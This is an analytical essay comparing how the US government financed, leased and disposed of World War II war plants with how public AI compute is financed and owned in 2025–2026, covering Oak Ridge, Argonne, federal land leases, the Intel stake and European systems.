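# Who controls state-funded AI compute once the emergency ends

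## How the United States came to own its war factories

When an emergency ends, governments that paid for factories must decide whether to sell them, give them away, scrap them, lease them out or keep running them. The choice determines who controls part of an industry for years afterward. The same question may arise over AI compute (the chips that train and run AI models, with the buildings, power and cooling they need) if states buy it in a crisis, and over model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model. No government has yet had to dispose of AI assets of this kind, so most of the evidence comes from older cases, above all the United States after 1945.

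According to the historian Gerald T. White's *Financing Industrial Expansion for War* (1949), the American government paid directly for about two-thirds of the roughly $25 billion that went into new industrial facilities during the Second World War. In 1917–1919 it had paid directly for about a tenth of $6 billion. White warns that the tenth understates public spending, because the War Department often let contractors include the cost of a new plant in the price of their supplies, so the public paid for the factory and the contractor kept it. The officials who designed the 1940 arrangements knew this history and meant not to repeat it.

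### Why firms would not build in 1940

In May 1940, as German armies pushed into France, President Roosevelt called for the capacity to make 50,000 planes a year. American aircraft companies could then make at most 15,000. Congress voted $400 million for 4,000 planes, and seven weeks later the War Department had signed contracts for 33 of them, according to *Expansion of Aircraft Production* in the official history *The Army Air Forces in World War II*.

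The companies feared that orders would stop before a new plant had paid for itself. The country was not at war, much of the public wanted to stay out, and nobody knew how long the emergency would last. Manufacturers had also spent ten years with more capacity than they could use. They remembered 1918, when the government cancelled contracts abruptly, left war goods on contractors' premises and paid claims slowly or not at all (Steinmeyer 1969, *Disposition of Surplus War Property*). Eugene Grace, who ran Bethlehem Steel, agreed that the war effort would need bigger steelworks but saw no commercial value in them afterward: "we are not warranted in spending our stockholders' money for the added plant."

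Tax law also discouraged firms from building war plants themselves. Aircraft makers estimated that they would need sixteen to twenty years to write off a new plant against their taxes. A firm could claim a deduction for a plant that lost its usefulness early, but only in the year it permanently abandoned the plant, when its profits would probably be low. According to Ethan Allen's 1944 study for the War Production Board, *Policies Governing Private Financing of Emergency Facilities*, businesses wanted the deduction while war orders were coming in, and they wanted to know before they built whether they would get it. Congress had also capped profits on aircraft contracts at 8 percent.

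Generous loans did not solve the problem. That summer Curtiss-Wright, the country's largest aircraft manufacturer, turned down an offer from the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), a federal lending agency that dated from the Depression, to lend it the whole cost of an engine plant near Cincinnati at 3 percent (Brady Helwig, *When the Government Owned Factories*, American Affairs, spring 2026). The company would have repaid the principal only out of the price of the engines it sold to the Army and Navy, at $800 an engine. It would also have received $22 million of interest-free working capital and owned the plant after the war.

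Helwig gives two reasons. Curtiss-Wright feared that orders would end early, and the profit cap was a problem because loan repayments included in the engine price would have inflated the company's apparent profit. The cap looks like the better explanation, because on those terms the company stood to lose very little if the orders stopped.

### The lease, step by step

The alternative came from two RFC lawyers, Clifford Durr and Hans Klagsbrunn. Durr reasoned that the government would have to put up most of the money, so it should own the plants. It could not run them all itself at the speed required, so it should lease them to companies that knew how to run them. Congress granted the necessary powers in June 1940 over the protests of Senator Robert Taft, who thought they would let the government go into any business it liked. In August the RFC set up a subsidiary, the Defense Plant Corporation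 (DPC), to carry out the plan.

The War Department, the Navy or a civilian war agency sponsored each project by asking the DPC for a plant, so the DPC did not choose what to build. *Construction Activities of the Reconstruction Finance Corporation* (1946), by the RFC's chairman, Charles B. Henderson, attributes $4.2 billion of the DPC's $9.0 billion in authorizations to the War Department and $2.4 billion to the War Production Board, which ran the civilian side of mobilization. In about 70 percent of cases the sponsor signed a "take-out agreement", under which it repaid a fixed share of the cost at once and promised the rest later, provided Congress voted the money. These agreements let sponsors stretch their budgets up to two and a half times as far as if they had built the plants themselves.

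The DPC then paid for the land, building and machinery and became their legal owner. It aimed to act on each request within twenty-four hours. The War Department phoned in its applications in the morning, lawyers turned them into contracts during the day, and the company had its money the next day.

Next a company leased the plant and ran it. The first lease went to the Packard Motor Car Company, which took on the Rolls-Royce aircraft engine after Henry Ford refused an order that was partly for the British. According to White, Packard would buy up to $8 million of machinery on the DPC's behalf. Britain put up another $16 million, since it was to receive two engines for every American one. Packard paid the DPC a rent of $1,500 for each engine it delivered to the US government. It could include that $1,500 in the engine's price but could charge the government nothing more for the machinery.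 The rent therefore passed from the Army to Packard and back to the government through the DPC. This let everyone see what the machinery cost, which in 1917 had been hidden in the price of the shells.

Finally, the lease often held a purchase option, a clause that let the operator buy the plant on set terms when the lease ended. Packard could buy all of the machinery, but not a selection of it, at the higher of two prices:

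- what the DPC had paid, plus 4 percent a year in interest, less 10 percent a year for depreciation;
- what the DPC had paid, plus 4 percent a year, less all the rent Packard had paid.

Assuming simple interest and straight-line depreciation on the original $8 million, if Packard had bought after three years, the first formula would have given a price of $8 million plus $0.96 million less $2.4 million, or $6.56 million. At Packard's planned output of 800 engines a month, the second formula would have given a figure below zero, because rent on the American third would have been about $400,000 a month and covered the cost of the machinery in under two years. Packard would have owed the higher figure, 82 percent of cost, despite the rent it had paid.

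Packard did not have to buy, though. A company would use its option if the machinery was worth more than the formula price at the end of the war. If it was worth less, the company could let the option lapse and leave the machinery with the government. The option therefore limited what the operator would pay without guaranteeing the government a minimum.

Helwig describes the arrangement as a division of risk. The government took the asset risk, the chance that a plant would be worthless in peacetime, and the company took the operating risk, the chance that it would run the plant badly or at a loss. Helwig is right about the asset risk but somewhat overstates the operating risk, because many operators sold to the military on cost-plus contracts, which repaid their costs and added a fee. Steinmeyer points out that those contracts also guaranteed the rent. The RFC carried a further risk that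 Helwig's description omits. At the end of 1945, sponsors still owed it about $2 billion under the take-out agreements, and whether they could pay depended on Congress.

The DPC lease is one form of an arrangement now known as government-owned, contractor-operated, or GOCO, in which the state holds title and a company runs the plant. The Pentagon still uses this arrangement. In another form used at the time, private firms ran some of the largest plants for the RFC's account, among them the $200 million Geneva steelworks in Utah, a tin smelter at Texas City and about $700 million worth of synthetic rubber plants. A firm that leases a plant runs its own business there, with room to operate as it sees fit and often an option to buy, whereas a firm that operates one for the government's account is closer to a hired manager.

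### The two rival schemes

Bankers and many industrialists pressed for ways to keep the plants in private hands. In a speech reported in January 1941, Emmet Connely, president of the Investment Bankers Association, urged businessmen to consider what would become of the government's new factories after the crisis. Allies of the bankers and industrialists on the National Defense Advisory Commission, the civilian board Roosevelt had put in charge of early mobilization, came up with two alternatives to public ownership.

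The first was the Emergency Plant Facilities contract of August 1940. A company borrowed from its bank and built the plant, and the government repaid the cost in sixty equal monthly installments. The company could then buy the government's interest; otherwise, the government took title. The contracts were unpopular. Repayment could not start until the plant was complete and an official had certified it. The government had to hold enough money to clear the whole debt while it kept paying interest to the bank, and bankers still counted the loan against the company's ordinary credit. The government approved $342 million of facilities under these contracts, a small fraction of what went through the DPC. Curtiss-Wright returned to the RFC in 1941 to ask for a DPC lease.

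The commission's first version of the contract, which Allen reproduces, let the contractor buy the plant at its "fair value" to the contractor, as set by arbitrators without regard to original cost. David Ginsburg, a lawyer on the commission's staff, objected in September 1940 that the government was paying every cent and taking every risk, and would then have to sell "at a price set in the trough of a glutted market". Based on what happened after the last war, he expected machinery to fetch little or nothing. He wanted the option price to be original cost less depreciation. The final contract offered that price or a negotiated one, which either side could refuse. Packard signed its lease, with a similar cost-based formula, in the same week that Ginsburg wrote his memorandum.

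White notes that the commission's contract also included a term meant to bar the government from ever using the plants for commercial purposes. If that term had become standard, it would have settled much of the later argument about public ownership before the war began.

The second alternative was a tax write-off. From October 1940 a firm that built a certified defense plant with its own money could deduct the cost at 20 percent a year, against the usual 5 percent for buildings and 10 percent for equipment. The company owned the plant, so the government had nothing to dispose of afterward. Firms used the write-off for some $6.5 billion of facilities, about a quarter of wartime manufacturing investment. But it drew in mostly small projects, and those that the War Department certified averaged less than $300,000. The deduction helped only firms with profits to deduct it from, and as Klagsbrunn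 put it, the tax benefit shortened the period of risk without removing it. According to Steinmeyer's figures for all wartime plant, the average privately financed addition up to October 1942 cost $270,000, and the average government-financed one cost $6.7 million.

So private money paid to expand existing businesses, while the government paid for the big new plants that no one was sure would be needed in peacetime.

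### How much it came to own

By the end of the war the Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) had financed about 2,300 facilities and owned between 10 and 12 percent of the country's industrial capacity. According to American Affairs, DPC plants produced 96 percent of the country's synthetic rubber, 90 percent of its magnesium, 71 percent of its aircraft and aircraft engines and 58 percent of its aluminum.

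Some writers put the government's share of industry at a fifth. They also count the Army's, the Navy's and the Maritime Commission's plants, and they value new plants at high wartime prices but old ones at prewar prices. Steinmeyer cites the economist A. D. H. Kaplan, who allowed for this and for plants with no peacetime use, and expected the government's share after the war to be nearer 15 percent. Even so, the addition was large. The National Bureau of Economic Research put the book value of all American manufacturing plant at about $23 billion at the end of 1939, and the new war plant finished or under construction by mid-1943 at almost $20 billion.

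Totals for the DPC's own spending run from under $7 billion to over $11 billion. They differ because they count different things.

| Total | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| $6.76 billion | The RFC's investment in the defense plant program as it stood on June 30, 1945 | Henderson |
| $8.97 billion | All DPC plant projects authorized from August 1940 to December 1945, whether or not the money went out | Henderson |
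| $9.2 billion | The combined worth of the 2,300 facilities, from the Treasury's final report on the RFC | American Affairs |
| "Over $11 billion" | John W. Snyder, the DPC's former executive vice president, recalling in 1980 what it had advanced | American Affairs |

Snyder's figure of about $11 billion is higher than the others, probably because it includes the $2.0 billion that the DPC approved for machine tools. Henderson's article gives that amount separately from the $8.97 billion, and together they come to $10.98 billion. But the tool program consisted mostly of guarantees. The RFC placed orders so that toolmakers would start work, and cancelled each order when a manufacturer bought the tool. By Henderson's account, the RFC ended up with less than $3 million of its own money in them, so $11 billion overstates what the public spent on plants. The lowest figure is a balance on one day,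 and may leave out what sponsors had already repaid. The $9.2 billion is close enough to the authorized total that it is probably the same sort of count.

### What the auditors found

These are estimates partly because the DPC itself never fully worked out what it had invested in each plant. The Comptroller General's auditors, whose report on the DPC went to Congress in 1947, found that "no accurate determination has been possible under the accounting methods employed". They also found that the DPC had not kept up with what its lessees were making and selling, and suggested that its records were in this state because so many of its officials were lawyers. When operators handed plants back, the DPC could not be sure that it had recovered everything it had paid for.

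It had expected some of this. By June 1943 it was trying to list its machine tools and then its factories, a job so large that the staff put the inventory on punch cards.

The gap in the records did practical harm at the end of a lease because so much depended on cost. Packard's option price, for example, started from "cost to DPC". If nobody can establish what a plant cost, nobody can calculate the price at which the tenant may buy it, and the landlord negotiates knowing less than the tenant. The same difficulty arose with the remaining sums due from sponsors, and with machinery that the government had installed inside a company's own works, which officials called "scrambled facilities", because someone had to know who owned each machine. The DPC's defenders, including Helwig, answer that its job was to get plants built fast, and that it did. That seems fair, but keeping an asset register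 costs little compared with building a factory.

Publicly bought AI chips in a company's own datacenter would probably be scrambled facilities in this sense.

### From one disposal agency to the next

When the war ended in November 1918, the government had no organization for selling what it no longer needed. The War Department first called officers together to plan one twenty days after the armistice. The Army tried sealed bids, fixed prices, auctions, mail order and its own shops. It held goods back for some months to protect the market, then pushed sales, cut them back in 1920, and forced stock out at low prices from 1921.

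The plants brought the lowest returns. By Steinmeyer's figures, the government sold sixty-seven installations, which had cost $467 million, to private industry for a return of 4 percent. Five munitions plants that DuPont had run cost $115 million and brought in $6.8 million. The government sold one West Virginia plant, which had cost $65 million, for $5 million, then spent more than that on lawsuits over the sale. The one large site it kept, Muscle Shoals in Alabama, later became the core of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the federal power company.

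Congress had these sales in mind when it began to plan during the next war. The planning started earlier, but the agencies kept changing. In order, those that handled domestic surplus (property that the agency owning it had declared it no longer needed) were these:

- **February 1944.** Roosevelt creates the Surplus War Property Administration to set policy. Fourteen other agencies do the selling.
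- **October 1944.** Congress passes the Surplus Property Act, with twenty objectives of which a good price is only one, and gives policy to a three-man Surplus Property Board.
- **1945.** A single Surplus Property Administrator, W. Stuart Symington, replaces the board. The RFC, which absorbs the DPC in July, goes on selling plants alongside the Treasury and other departments.
- **January 1946.** Symington's functions pass to the War Assets Corporation.
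- **March 1946.** The War Assets Administration (WAA) takes over both the policy and most of the domestic selling. By the fall it employs more than 58,000 people.
- **1949.** Congress winds up the WAA and hands what is left to the new General Services Administration.

Some delay was hard to avoid. Klagsbrunn told senators during the war that he could not firmly mark any plant for sale, because the military might need it again the next day. Time reported that several plants declared "surplus" a month earlier were already returning to war production. The DPC could still negotiate conditional sales and leases in advance, and it did so for more than seventy plants.

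The Senate Committee on Expenditures in the Executive Departments found in *Investigation of Surplus Property and Its Disposal* (1948) that the government had handled disposal better than after 1918 but had repeated many of the same mistakes. With each reorganization, the new agency had to absorb the old one's staff, train more people and write new procedures while surplus piled up, and buyers could not keep track of the rules. No single agency had power over both policy and sales until almost seven months after Japan surrendered.

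## What governments finance and own of AI compute in 2026

In 1945 the United States owned hundreds of war plants. A similar list of government-owned AI compute would be hard to draw up today, because public support takes many forms, including leased machines at national laboratories, federal land under private datacenters, shares in a chipmaker, and tax relief. The partners in some of the biggest projects have not announced who will own the chips, and the owner has the first say over them when an agreement ends.

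### Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge

In November 2025 President Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department program to speed up research by linking the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and instruments with AI. The department counts four new machines as part of the program: Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, and Equinox and Solstice at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. The government owns both laboratories, and contractors operate them.

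Lux, a machine with a little over 4,000 AI chips from the American chipmaker AMD, has the clearest terms. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility, the laboratory's supercomputing center, operates it for the department. "ORNL is not buying the system, but we are leasing it," Gina Tourassi, who heads computing at the laboratory, told GovCIO Media for *Genesis Mission Spurs New Government-Industry Partnership Model* (2026). The laboratory supplies the space, power and cooling. The public side is the tenant in this arrangement, whereas the companies were the tenants under the DPC's leases.

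The laboratory and AMD have not named the machine's owner in their announcements. AMD is the most likely owner, since it is "co-investing". The first press release also gave the cloud company Oracle a role, but all references to Oracle disappeared around early 2026, according to supercomputing specialist Glenn Lockwood's published notes on these systems.

Half of the machine's 3.5 million node-hours a year go to the Genesis Mission, and paying users get the other half. (A node is one server, here with eight AI chips, and a node-hour is one hour's use of it.) AMD takes some of the paid time for its own development and testing and can pass some to partners. Other customers must each commit to at least 175,000 node-hours per six months, so the paid half has room for at most five of them at once, and fewer after AMD's share.

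Lockwood understands that AMD buys its time from the laboratory at something like cost. If so, the laboratory pays rent for the machine and AMD pays the laboratory to use it. Packard's arrangement was similarly circular, but its contract stated the rent. The announcements about Lux give neither the rent nor the price AMD pays.

They also leave out when the lease ends and whether the laboratory may then buy the machine. Paid projects can run for up to five years, so the laboratory presumably expects to keep Lux at least that long. By then the chips will probably be worth a small part of their price, and who gets them may matter less than who gets the government-owned space and power they used.

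Discovery comes under "the traditional procurement model", with competing bids, and only Lux comes under the new public-private partnership model, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Public-Private Partnership Model, Two Supercomputers* (2025). A department official described both Oak Ridge machines as a deal in which the companies provide the equipment and capital and both sides share the computing, according to The Star's *US Department of Energy forms $1 billion supercomputer and AI partnership* (2025), but that description fits only Lux.

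The traditional model can include lease financing. The Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility's 2024 tender for Discovery already included a draft lease. In January 2026 UT-Battelle, the contractor that runs the laboratory, asked banks and leasing companies about "lease-to-own" finance for the machine (GovContractFinder, *Financing Options for Supercomputer Hardware at Oak Ridge National Laboratory*, 2026). The Bid Lab's *Financing Options for Supercomputer Hardware at Oak Ridge National Laboratory* (2026) lists the amount as $350 million to $450 million over about five years at fixed interest. Under this type of lease, the laboratory owns the machine once it has made the payments. Discovery should be ready for use in 2029, so if payments start then, it will become public property in about 2034.

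This is close to the Emergency Plant Facilities contract of 1940, except that no company is waiting to buy the government out.

The department's main argument for the Lux model is speed. It announced Lux and Discovery on the same day in October 2025. Lux appeared on the Top500 list of the fastest supercomputers in November 2026, but Discovery will not arrive until 2028. Defenders of the DPC make much the same argument for the DPC.

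### Equinox and Solstice at Argonne

The Argonne machines are much larger, and much less about them is settled. Equinox is to have 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell AI chips, and Solstice 100,000. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* (2025) described a model of "shared investments and shared computing power". It did not specify either side's share, who would own the chips or when the arrangement would end. In the meantime, Oracle was to give the department's researchers access to its own AI computing.

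The department expected construction of Equinox to begin immediately and delivery in 2026. But Argonne National Laboratory's *Next-Generation AI Systems* lists both Equinox and Solstice as "in the planning stages", with Equinox to go into an existing laboratory building, and the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *Genesis Mission* page describes both as in early development. Lockwood could not work out who was paying for Solstice or where it would be located.

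In July 2026 Argonne asked the public for ideas about financing a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation" that it wants to build on its grounds, with computing on the scale of 100,000 GPUs and Nvidia as anchor partner, as Smith (2026) reported in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center*. This is probably Solstice in a new form, an inference based on the matching size, site and chip supplier. Argonne wants mostly private money and estimates that it will need at least $6 billion of it in the first eighteen months, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). It also asked how the center should be governed, who should have access and how to divide up the computing time.

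Nine months after the announcement, the laboratory was still collecting suggestions on the terms that will decide who controls the machine. Investors who put up $6 billion will want either title to the chips or a long, firm claim on their use. The public side would then own the land and perhaps the building, and would get whatever share of computing time it had negotiated.

CASC (2026), a coalition of 112 research computing organizations, wrote to Argonne in August asking it to keep an affordable tier for academic researchers and students, and to let groups of smaller institutions reserve time together. CASC has an interest here, since its members would run much of that access. But it is right to ask now, because a laboratory that has sold most of its computing time in advance has little left to set aside. On its *Genesis Mission* site, the U.S. Department of Energy promises to open "parts"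 of the platform to qualified researchers, innovators and companies, which leaves the department a great deal of discretion.

### Private datacenters on federal land

The government contributes only land when it invites companies to build datacenters on its property. The U.S. Department of Energy picked four sites for such datacenters in 2025: Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Paducah uranium enrichment plant in Kentucky and the Savannah River nuclear site in South Carolina.

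The U.S. Department of Energy's *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) offers long leases on about 245 acres at Oak Ridge for a datacenter. The tenant designs, finances, builds, owns and runs the datacenter, takes the land as it is, and arranges and pays for its own power connection. The department does not commit to buying anything from it. Part of the land is the site of K-25, a uranium enrichment plant that the Manhattan Project built during the Second World War.

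The terms for the end of the lease are almost the reverse of Packard's, because the government chooses what to keep. In 1945 it was left with whatever the operators did not want. Under this lease, it can keep all or part of what the tenant has built, "without compensation", or make the tenant demolish it and restore the land at the tenant's expense. The tenant must also post a bond to cover the demolition.

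The value of this option depends on what counts as an "improvement". The word covers buildings, and probably the cooling and electrical plant fixed to them. The definitions in the final lease will determine whether it also includes server racks, which a tenant can unplug and take away. A tenant that knows it will lose the building without compensation also has little reason to spend money on it in the last years of the lease.

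The lease terms give the government some say before then. Its staff may enter at any time in an emergency, but only for purposes consistent with the tenant's permitted use, which falls well short of a right to take over the computers. The tenant needs approval to sublet, transfer the lease or pledge it as security. The government may also end the lease early, on conditions the two sides have not yet written.

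Other sites are further along or larger. In July 2026 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the department's nuclear weapons agency, chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a phased lease at Savannah River for a one-gigawatt datacenter with its own power plant (NNSA (2026)). That much power could run several hundred thousand current AI chips, several times as many as Solstice.

The armed forces have begun to do the same. In October 2025 the Air Force invited bids for datacenter leases on five bases. Military leases generally run under a statute that dates from 1947, when the services were deciding what to do with land and plants left over from the war. The tenant must pay at least fair market value, in cash or in kind, and the lease may give the tenant first refusal if the government later decides to sell.

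### Shares, loans and tax relief

In August 2025 the US government acquired 9.9 percent of Intel for $8.9 billion, or $20.47 a share, according to the company's announcement. Intel is the biggest American company that both designs and manufactures advanced chips. The government paid with money it had already awarded Intel: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act of 2022, which subsidizes chip factories, and $3.2 billion for a program to make secure chips for the military. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters.

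Such a stake avoids many of the problems of 1945. The stock market prices the shares every day, so nobody has to inventory machine tools or estimate what a magnesium plant would sell for. But the shares give the government little say over what Intel's factories make, and selling them would not change who runs the factories. The closest thing to control is a warrant to buy another 5 percent of Intel at $20 a share. The government can use it only if Intel's stake in its manufacturing business falls below 51 percent, so the warrant mainly deters Intel from selling off the factories.

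A lender takes ownership only if the borrower defaults. Bidders for the Oak Ridge land may apply to the Energy Department's Loan Programs Office, but they must show that they would not receive federal support twice for the same project. If many borrowers defaulted on loans like these, the government could end up owning datacenters it never decided to buy.

A purchase commitment, in which the state promises in advance to buy a plant's output, does not give it ownership of the plant. The Oak Ridge leases include no purchase commitment. At Lux, companies instead promise to buy time from a public laboratory.

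Tax relief probably reaches more AI compute than any of the arrangements above. The tax law of July 2025 lets American companies deduct the full cost of equipment such as servers in the year they start using it. It also raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent. As with the write-off of 1940, companies keep ownership of everything they buy.

### Two public systems in Europe

EuroHPC, through which the EU and its member states jointly buy supercomputers, works much more like a conventional owner. In 2026 it chose the French company Bull to lead a €387 million contract for LUMI-AI, the planned successor to a supercomputer at Kajaani in Finland. It was Bull's first big order since the French government renationalized the company, according to Kelly (2026), in *EuroHPC selects Bull to lead €387m Lumi-AI supercomputer contract*. France therefore owns the seller and, as an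 EU member state, is also one of the buyers.

EuroHPC's founding rules make it the owner of its top machines and, unusually, set out how it can dispose of them. Some years after a machine passes its acceptance tests, the governing board may transfer it to the host center, sell it to someone else or scrap it. A host that takes over the machine pays its remaining value. If LUMI-AI follows the same rules, its owner will know these options before delivery. The EU also plans AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 chips each, funded mostly with private money. These look more like Argonne's plan than like LUMI.

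Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI, opened in 2025 with about 5,400 Nvidia chips. The government paid £225 million for it, the University of Bristol runs it, and researchers apply for time on it.

The table sets the main arrangements side by side. "Not stated" means that the partners' announcements leave the point out.

| Arrangement | Land and building | Chips | Operator | Who may use it | At the end |
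|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Federal | Private owner, not named | Oak Ridge laboratory | Genesis Mission (half), paying users including AMD (half) | Not stated |
| Discovery | Federal | Finance company's interest until paid off, if lease-to-own goes ahead | Oak Ridge laboratory | Researchers, as with the laboratory's earlier machines | Laboratory owns the machine |
| Equinox and Solstice | On the Argonne campus; Equinox in an existing laboratory building | Not stated | Not stated; probably Argonne | Department researchers and the partners; shares not stated | Not stated |
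| Datacenter leases at Oak Ridge | Federal land, tenant's building | Tenant | Tenant | Tenant's customers | Tenant clears the site, or the government keeps the structures free |
| Intel stake | Intel | Intel | Intel | Intel's customers | No end date; government may sell its shares |
| LUMI-AI | Host center | EuroHPC, if the usual rules apply | Host center | European researchers and companies | Transfer, sale or scrapping |

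### Emergency powers so far

The United States has used emergency powers for AI compute, mostly to secure electricity. President Trump declared a national energy emergency on January 20, 2025. In May, the Energy Department began using a wartime clause of the Federal Power Act to order aging power stations to stay open, first a Michigan coal plant that was about to close. The owners kept ownership of their plants and recovered the cost from electricity customers.

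In April 2026 the president issued determinations on energy and grid equipment under the Defense Production Act, the Korean War law that lets the government steer private industry for national defense. A determination is a formal finding that the country needs something industry will not supply in time, and it allows federal purchases, purchase commitments and loans. In October 2023 President Biden had used the Act to make companies report on the training and safety testing of their largest AI models, but Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

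The same part of the Act lets the government install equipment it owns in private plants and later sell or transfer it to the plants' owners. AI chips installed this way would be scrambled facilities with one likely buyer, since the Act names the plant's owner as the recipient.

The April determinations cover power and the grid. Using the Act to put federal chips in private datacenters would need a separate legal basis.

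### How the balance differs from 1945

The government's direct share of spending on AI compute is probably a few percent at most, compared with about two-thirds of spending on new industrial facilities in the Second World War.

In July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, put federal commitments to expanding the Genesis Mission at more than $5 billion (Burt 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). Much of that goes to research, including 278 projects announced the same week, so spending on machines must be lower than the total. Some of the money may not be new. Lockwood notes that the program began without additional funding, and understands that the $293 million announced in March 2026 came out of other Department of Energy research budgets.

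Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, according to their financial reports. That is about eighty times the whole federal commitment, though the comparison is inexact because the companies' total includes warehouses and offices and the federal figure probably covers several years. Adding the $39 billion in manufacturing grants that Congress authorized in the CHIPS Act would narrow the gap but not close it.

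Energy Secretary Chris Wright told a conference in May 2026 that the government would neither design nor build the biggest new machines. Companies can afford to do both because they expect commercial customers. In 1940, aircraft makers expected their orders to stop, so the state had to build the factories.

An emergency that only increased the government's need for computing might therefore change little about ownership. The government could rent more capacity, or use the Defense Production Act to put its orders ahead of other customers'. It would start to own AI compute on a large scale if it needed something that private investors would not build, or if those investors ran out of money.

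A blockade of Taiwan, where most of the world's advanced chips are made, would be an emergency of that kind. American companies would want new chip factories but would worry, as Curtiss-Wright did, about what the factories would be worth once Taiwanese supply returned. Washington would probably have to pay, and would end up owning chip factories more than datacenters. A war could also create demand for hardened or secret computing sites with no commercial use, which would be hard to sell later, as the munitions plants were after 1918.

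A collapse in AI investment would work differently. If lenders pulled out and the government decided it could not leave half-built datacenters idle, it might lend to the firms, take shares in them or buy the datacenters. The Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC) began as this kind of lender in 1932, eight years before it owned a war plant. The chips would already be in the borrowers' buildings and dependent on their power contracts, so the firms that had just failed to pay for the chips would be best placed to buy them back.

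## The case for selling to the firm already running the plant

After 1945, the company that had run a war plant often bought it. Many officials and businessmen thought the government should sell quickly to that company and then get out of the industry. Steinmeyer lists the five largest sales in the last quarter of 1946, all of which went to wartime operators: Republic Steel, Inland Steel, Douglas Aircraft, and Dow, which bought two plants.

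Some people favored selling to the firm already running the plant because they objected to state ownership as such. Others, mostly officials with plants to sell, thought no other buyer could put a plant back to work as fast.

### The objection to state ownership

In 1940 Senator Taft feared that the government would end up in every line of business, even farming. His second complaint, that a corporation of this kind would be "gone forever from the care of Congress", proved more accurate. The Defense Plant Corporation (DPC) spent billions without waiting for yearly votes and kept poor accounts of the money.

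Emmet Connely told businessmen in 1941 that if they backed direct government financing they would find "plenty of allies" among people "with a socialist bent". Connely spoke for investment bankers, who stood to earn fees when companies raised money privately, but there is still a serious economic argument against government ownership. A government factory does not have to earn a profit, and private firms' taxes help pay for it. If it sells into the same market, it can undercut those firms, which have lenders to repay.

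Helwig answers in American Affairs that Taft offered no other way to get the planes built. That works for 1940, but someone who accepted public plants for the war could still want them sold afterward.

The U.S. Congress adopted part of this view in the *Surplus Property Act of 1944*. One of the law's aims was to help restore "a peace-time economy of free independent private enterprise". But the same clause calls for as many independent operators in trade as possible, so it supports selling to private buyers without favoring the company that ran the plant.

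A sale did not always end the government's involvement. Republic agreed to pay $35 million for the South Chicago steel plant it had run, but only $5 million of that was in cash, according to TIME's *Big Steel Buys Again*. The rest was due at $1.5 million a year for twenty years, so the government gave up title and became Republic's creditor into the 1960s.

### The cost of an idle plant

The Truman Committee, which policed war spending for the Senate, warned in *Outlines of Problems of Conversion from War Production* (1943) that some towns dependent on war plants would become ghost towns. It thought most of the plants could make civilian goods if the government priced the plants realistically. Wartime construction was expensive, and a plant laid out for a particular weapon was worth less to a peacetime manufacturer than a plant of the same cost designed for the manufacturer's own product.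 If the price was too high, nobody would buy and the government would recover nothing.

The committee wanted operators to open talks with the DPC at once, almost two years before the war ended. Most lacked the cash to buy outright, so it suggested leases with an option to buy, under which the rent might count toward the price. It also insisted on no gifts to "favored corporations".

According to TIME, DPC officials warned senators that workers drift away from a plant with an uncertain future, which lowers what a buyer will pay. The operator already had a workforce, and the DPC was ready to lend a buyer the entire price.

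In 1946 James Daley, head of the industrial division at the War Assets Administration (WAA), urged his superiors to let U.S. Steel buy the Geneva steelworks, which the company had run during the war. He argued that U.S. Steel had the working capital, would hire 5,000 men, would need no more public money and, given its position in the industry, was likely to keep the plant open. He also claimed that the sale would help family farming because farm implements contain steel, but that argument applied equally to any buyer. Steinmeyer calls the sale the easy way out for the WAA. That seems right, though the agency still held $3.4 billion of plants and so had some reason to prefer easy sales.

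Operators did not always want the plants they ran. By September 1946 only a handful of the processing units in the 24 government-financed aviation gasoline plants were running. Oil companies had spent more than twice as much of their own money on wartime expansion, and they used their own refineries first. Aircraft makers had grown so far beyond peacetime demand that the early buyers of aircraft plants came mostly from other industries. The case for selling to the operator therefore depends on its having customers for the output, as the steel companies did.

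### Steelworks that only one company could use

The argument is strongest where the government had built inside a company's own works. The War Assets Administration (WAA) sold Carnegie-Illinois, a U.S. Steel subsidiary, the government facilities it had operated at Homestead, Duquesne and Braddock in Pennsylvania. TIME reported that these plants "were not complete in themselves". The builders had tied them into existing Carnegie units to save time early in the war, and any other firm would have had to spend millions more before it could run them.

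TIME gives the price of the three Pennsylvania plants as $65,013,000, and Steinmeyer gives it as $63,013,000. The figures differ by one digit, so one is probably a misprint. Steinmeyer's account of the payment suggests that the higher figure is correct. In August 1946 U.S. Steel paid the WAA $77,490,375, of which $12,242,059 was a first installment on Geneva. The remaining $65,248,316 was for the three plants. This is about $235,000 above TIME's price, perhaps because of adjustments at closing, but more than $2.2 million above Steinmeyer's.

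The plants had cost $120,182,000, and the government recovered 54 percent of that from the sale. The WAA put the figure at 73 percent because it included the rent Carnegie-Illinois had already paid, about $23 million by my arithmetic.

 Rent paid for the wartime use of the plants, so 54 percent is the better measure of the sale.

The WAA also called the price 100 percent of "fair value", a term that is ambiguous when only one company can use a plant. To another steelmaker, the Pennsylvania facilities were worth their value as a working plant minus the millions needed to make them operate independently. To Carnegie-Illinois, they could be worth as much as the cost of building the same capacity again. Any price between those two would have left both the company and the government better off than no sale.

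Bethlehem Steel paid far more in proportion. TIME reported that it bought all the government's steelmaking facilities on its own land, mainly coke ovens and blast furnaces at four works, for the $22 million they had cost to build. Some people at the time thought certain war plants might be worth as little as a quarter of their cost, but coke ovens and blast furnaces needed little or no conversion. Bethlehem's president, Eugene Grace, had seen no commercial value in such plants during the buildup, but he now had a further reason to buy them: "We like to be our own landlord."

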